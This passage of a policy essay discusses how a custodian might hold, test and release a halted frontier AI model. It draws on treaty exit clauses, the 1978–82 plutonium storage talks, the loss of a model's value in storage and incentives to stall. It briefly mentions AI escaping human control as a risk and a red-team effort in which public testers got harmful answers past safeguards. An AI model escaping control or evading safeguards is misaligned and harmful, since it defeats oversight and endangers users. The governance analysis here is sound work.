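For limited uses, the custodian would run the model itself and let approved organisations send it questions. The Commerce Department allowed something similar in June, when it let listed organisations use Mythos 5. Four days later, it withdrew its order altogether.

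Destruction needs the widest agreement because nobody can reverse it. It is also impossible to verify that every copy is gone, so a thief might still have the model after the defenders had destroyed theirs. Governments have repeatedly postponed destroying the smallpox virus, partly because they feared hidden stocks. If governments do destroy a model, the custodian should keep a set of prompts and the model's responses to them, so that investigators can recognise a leftover copy.

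### How treaties end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how countries might end a whole agreement to limit AI. Finke assumes the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power developers may use for training, much as MIRI's draft would, and compares this agreement with earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer.

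None of these treaties sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulate how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, ran for 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

Finke compares possible exit conditions using four criteria. The most important is accuracy. An accurate condition is one that countries meet only when they have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to game it. The second criterion is how much sovereignty each country keeps. The third is verifiability, which means that the condition leaves no doubt about whether countries have met it. The last is precedent, or whether the condition has worked in earlier treaties. The table gives Finke's grades for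 six conditions and adds the nearest equivalent for a single model.

| Condition for ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Equivalent for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | Custody expires on a set date |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | A country reclaims its model in an emergency |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Nothing goes wrong while researchers run the model |
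| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low | An international laboratory takes over the model |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Researchers explain the halt and a fix passes tests |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | The custodian sets release criteria after the transfer |

No single condition does well on everything, so Finke combines several. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the countries could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

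### Releasing one model

An accurate condition should be easier to write for releasing one model than for ending a treaty, because a custodian can test the model it holds, while treaty members have to judge systems that nobody has built yet. Finke also points out that countries might reject an expert council's overall forecast of catastrophe because they weigh the risks differently, and suggests they could ask the council narrower questions. For a halted model, the obvious one is whether the behaviour that caused the halt still occurs after the fix.

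Even direct testing can miss weaknesses. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A custodian should therefore not treat a model that withstood a small team as safe for millions of users.

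Outsiders may not be able to check the evidence for a release. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The body that decides on a release should therefore see all the evidence and publish a list of what it relied on, even where it must withhold the details.

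Finke's withdrawal clause would not suit custody, because a country that could withdraw its halted model on four months' notice could escape any investigation that took longer. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to give members time to respond to a competitor outside the agreement. A custody treaty should require a departing member to leave its models with the custodian until the body that normally approves releases agrees to release them.

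Countries can also raise a limit on training in small steps and lower it again if something goes wrong. A custodian can switch off supervised access just as easily, but it cannot recall weights that leak after it returns them, so it should try supervised access first.

It would be safer to agree on general criteria for ending custody before training and have an independent body approve the specific tests soon after the trigger. A custodian that sets the criteria after receiving the model could make them impossible to meet. Leaving the specific tests until after the trigger is useful because nobody knows before a halt what the model will do.

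### The plutonium talks of 1978 to 1982

Countries have already failed to agree on release terms for another dangerous asset, surplus plutonium. In December 1978 the IAEA's director general convened a group of experts to design a scheme for exercising the agency's right to require deposits of the material.

According to *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983), the group spent three years on a single plan. In early 1982 some developing countries proposed a looser plan, and three other countries responded with a stricter one. The group sent all three plans to the IAEA's board without recommending any.

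The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) reprints the rules for returning plutonium under each plan:

- **The original plan:** The owner would state how it intended to use the plutonium. The IAEA would return it promptly if satisfied that the use was peaceful, open to inspection and would not create a stockpile.
- **The looser plan:** Countries would take part voluntarily and decide for themselves how much plutonium was surplus. The IAEA would return it promptly on request and rely on its ordinary inspections.
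- **The stricter plan:** The IAEA would assess the intended use before returning anything. If the owner did not supply the necessary information, its request would go no further. The director general could refer disputes to an advisory body of participating countries.

Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, identifies three obstacles: deciding what counted as surplus plutonium, where to store it and when to release it. The main dispute was over whether the IAEA could withhold plutonium if it doubted that the owner would use it peacefully. A developer and a custodian would have much the same argument over whether the developer could reclaim a model on demand or the custodian could keep it until satisfied.

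These talks took place before any country had deposited plutonium under the scheme. Agreement would probably be harder if one side already held the other's property, which is another reason to settle release terms before a halt. Urgency also affects whether countries reach agreement. The IAEA adds that interest in such schemes faded partly because countries were building fewer nuclear plants than expected. When nine countries took up the subject again in 1992, they aimed for a more modest system of declaring their stocks and controlling transfers.

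One useful part of the original plan let a country show that it was not stockpiling by keeping its stocks at fuel plants below a limit agreed in advance. For a halted model, the parties could similarly agree in advance on the number of test runs and the highest acceptable failure rate, which would leave less to argue about later.

### Losing value in storage

A halted model can lose most of its commercial value within months if other developers keep advancing, whereas plutonium remains useful after years in storage. Customers pay a premium for the best model available, but once rivals match it, its price falls towards the cost of running it.

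*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizons of AI models double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. At that rate, time horizons would double five times during eighteen months of custody, a factor of 32. If the halted model had a time horizon of one working day, the best new models would by then have a time horizon of 32 working days.

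A worldwide halt would slow this loss but might not stop it. Finke notes that better training data and algorithms would continue to improve AI even under a limit on computing power. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a halt lengthens the doubling time to 12 months.

| Time in custody | Growth in time horizons at the current pace | Growth during a worldwide halt (illustrative) |
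|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 2.8 times |
| 5 years | About 100,000 times | 32 times |

At the current pace, Finke's five-year term would leave a developer with a model of little more than historical interest.

A 32-fold difference in time horizon does not mean the model is worth 1/32 of its former price. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more steadily as task length multiplied, so comparing time horizons by ratio is more meaningful for frontier models.

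Benchmarks may also exaggerate how quickly an older model becomes uncompetitive in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the estimates predicted. A developer might therefore still have something to sell after a year, particularly if the same trigger had halted its rivals' models.

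### When nobody decides in time

If the parties miss their deadline for deciding what to do with the model and it automatically goes back to the developer, the developer gains from delay. It could send its engineers late, dispute every test or be slow to find old training logs. OpenAI's plan for CAISI evaluations has the same weakness.

If custody continues automatically, the custodian can keep an interesting model without justifying itself and has little reason to finish the investigation. Meanwhile, the developer loses some of the model's value every month and may accept unreasonable conditions to get it back.

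To see how much delay could matter, suppose for illustration that a completed investigation would have a 25% chance of clearing the model, and that if either side stalled, there would be a 60% chance of the deadline passing before the investigation was complete.

| Default | Who gains from stalling | Outcome that side wants | Chance without stalling | Chance with stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic return | Developer | The developer gets the model back | 25% | 70% |
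| Automatic continuation | Custodian | The custodian keeps the model | 75% | 90% |

A fixed term, renewable by a different body, would weaken both incentives. Custody might last six months, and then a court or independent panel would decide whether to extend it. The custodian would have to show what it had learned and why it needed more time. The developer could no longer get its model back by stalling until the term ended, because the court or panel could extend custody if the developer had obstructed the research, and the extra months would cost the developer money.

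The body that renews an order has to be separate from the one that issued it. The FRONTIER Act would not meet this requirement, because it would let the Commerce Secretary renew the Secretary's own orders.

The renewing body also needs options besides extending or ending custody. No responsible body would release a dangerous model just to punish a slow custodian, and the custodian would know that. The renewing body should therefore be able to replace the research managers or assign the work to another laboratory's staff without moving the model.

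Renewal dates also have drawbacks. Finke warns that the end of a fixed term gives interested parties an obvious time to lobby, and that developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare to expand quickly. A developer awaiting its model could reserve computing power for the day after the deadline. The panel's members should have secure appointments and no financial ties to the developer or its rivals.

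If the panel also misses its deadline, the safest default would be to seal the model so that neither side could run it. A seal would still hurt the developer more than the government, because the model would keep losing value, so the government should pay the developer for each day the panel is late.
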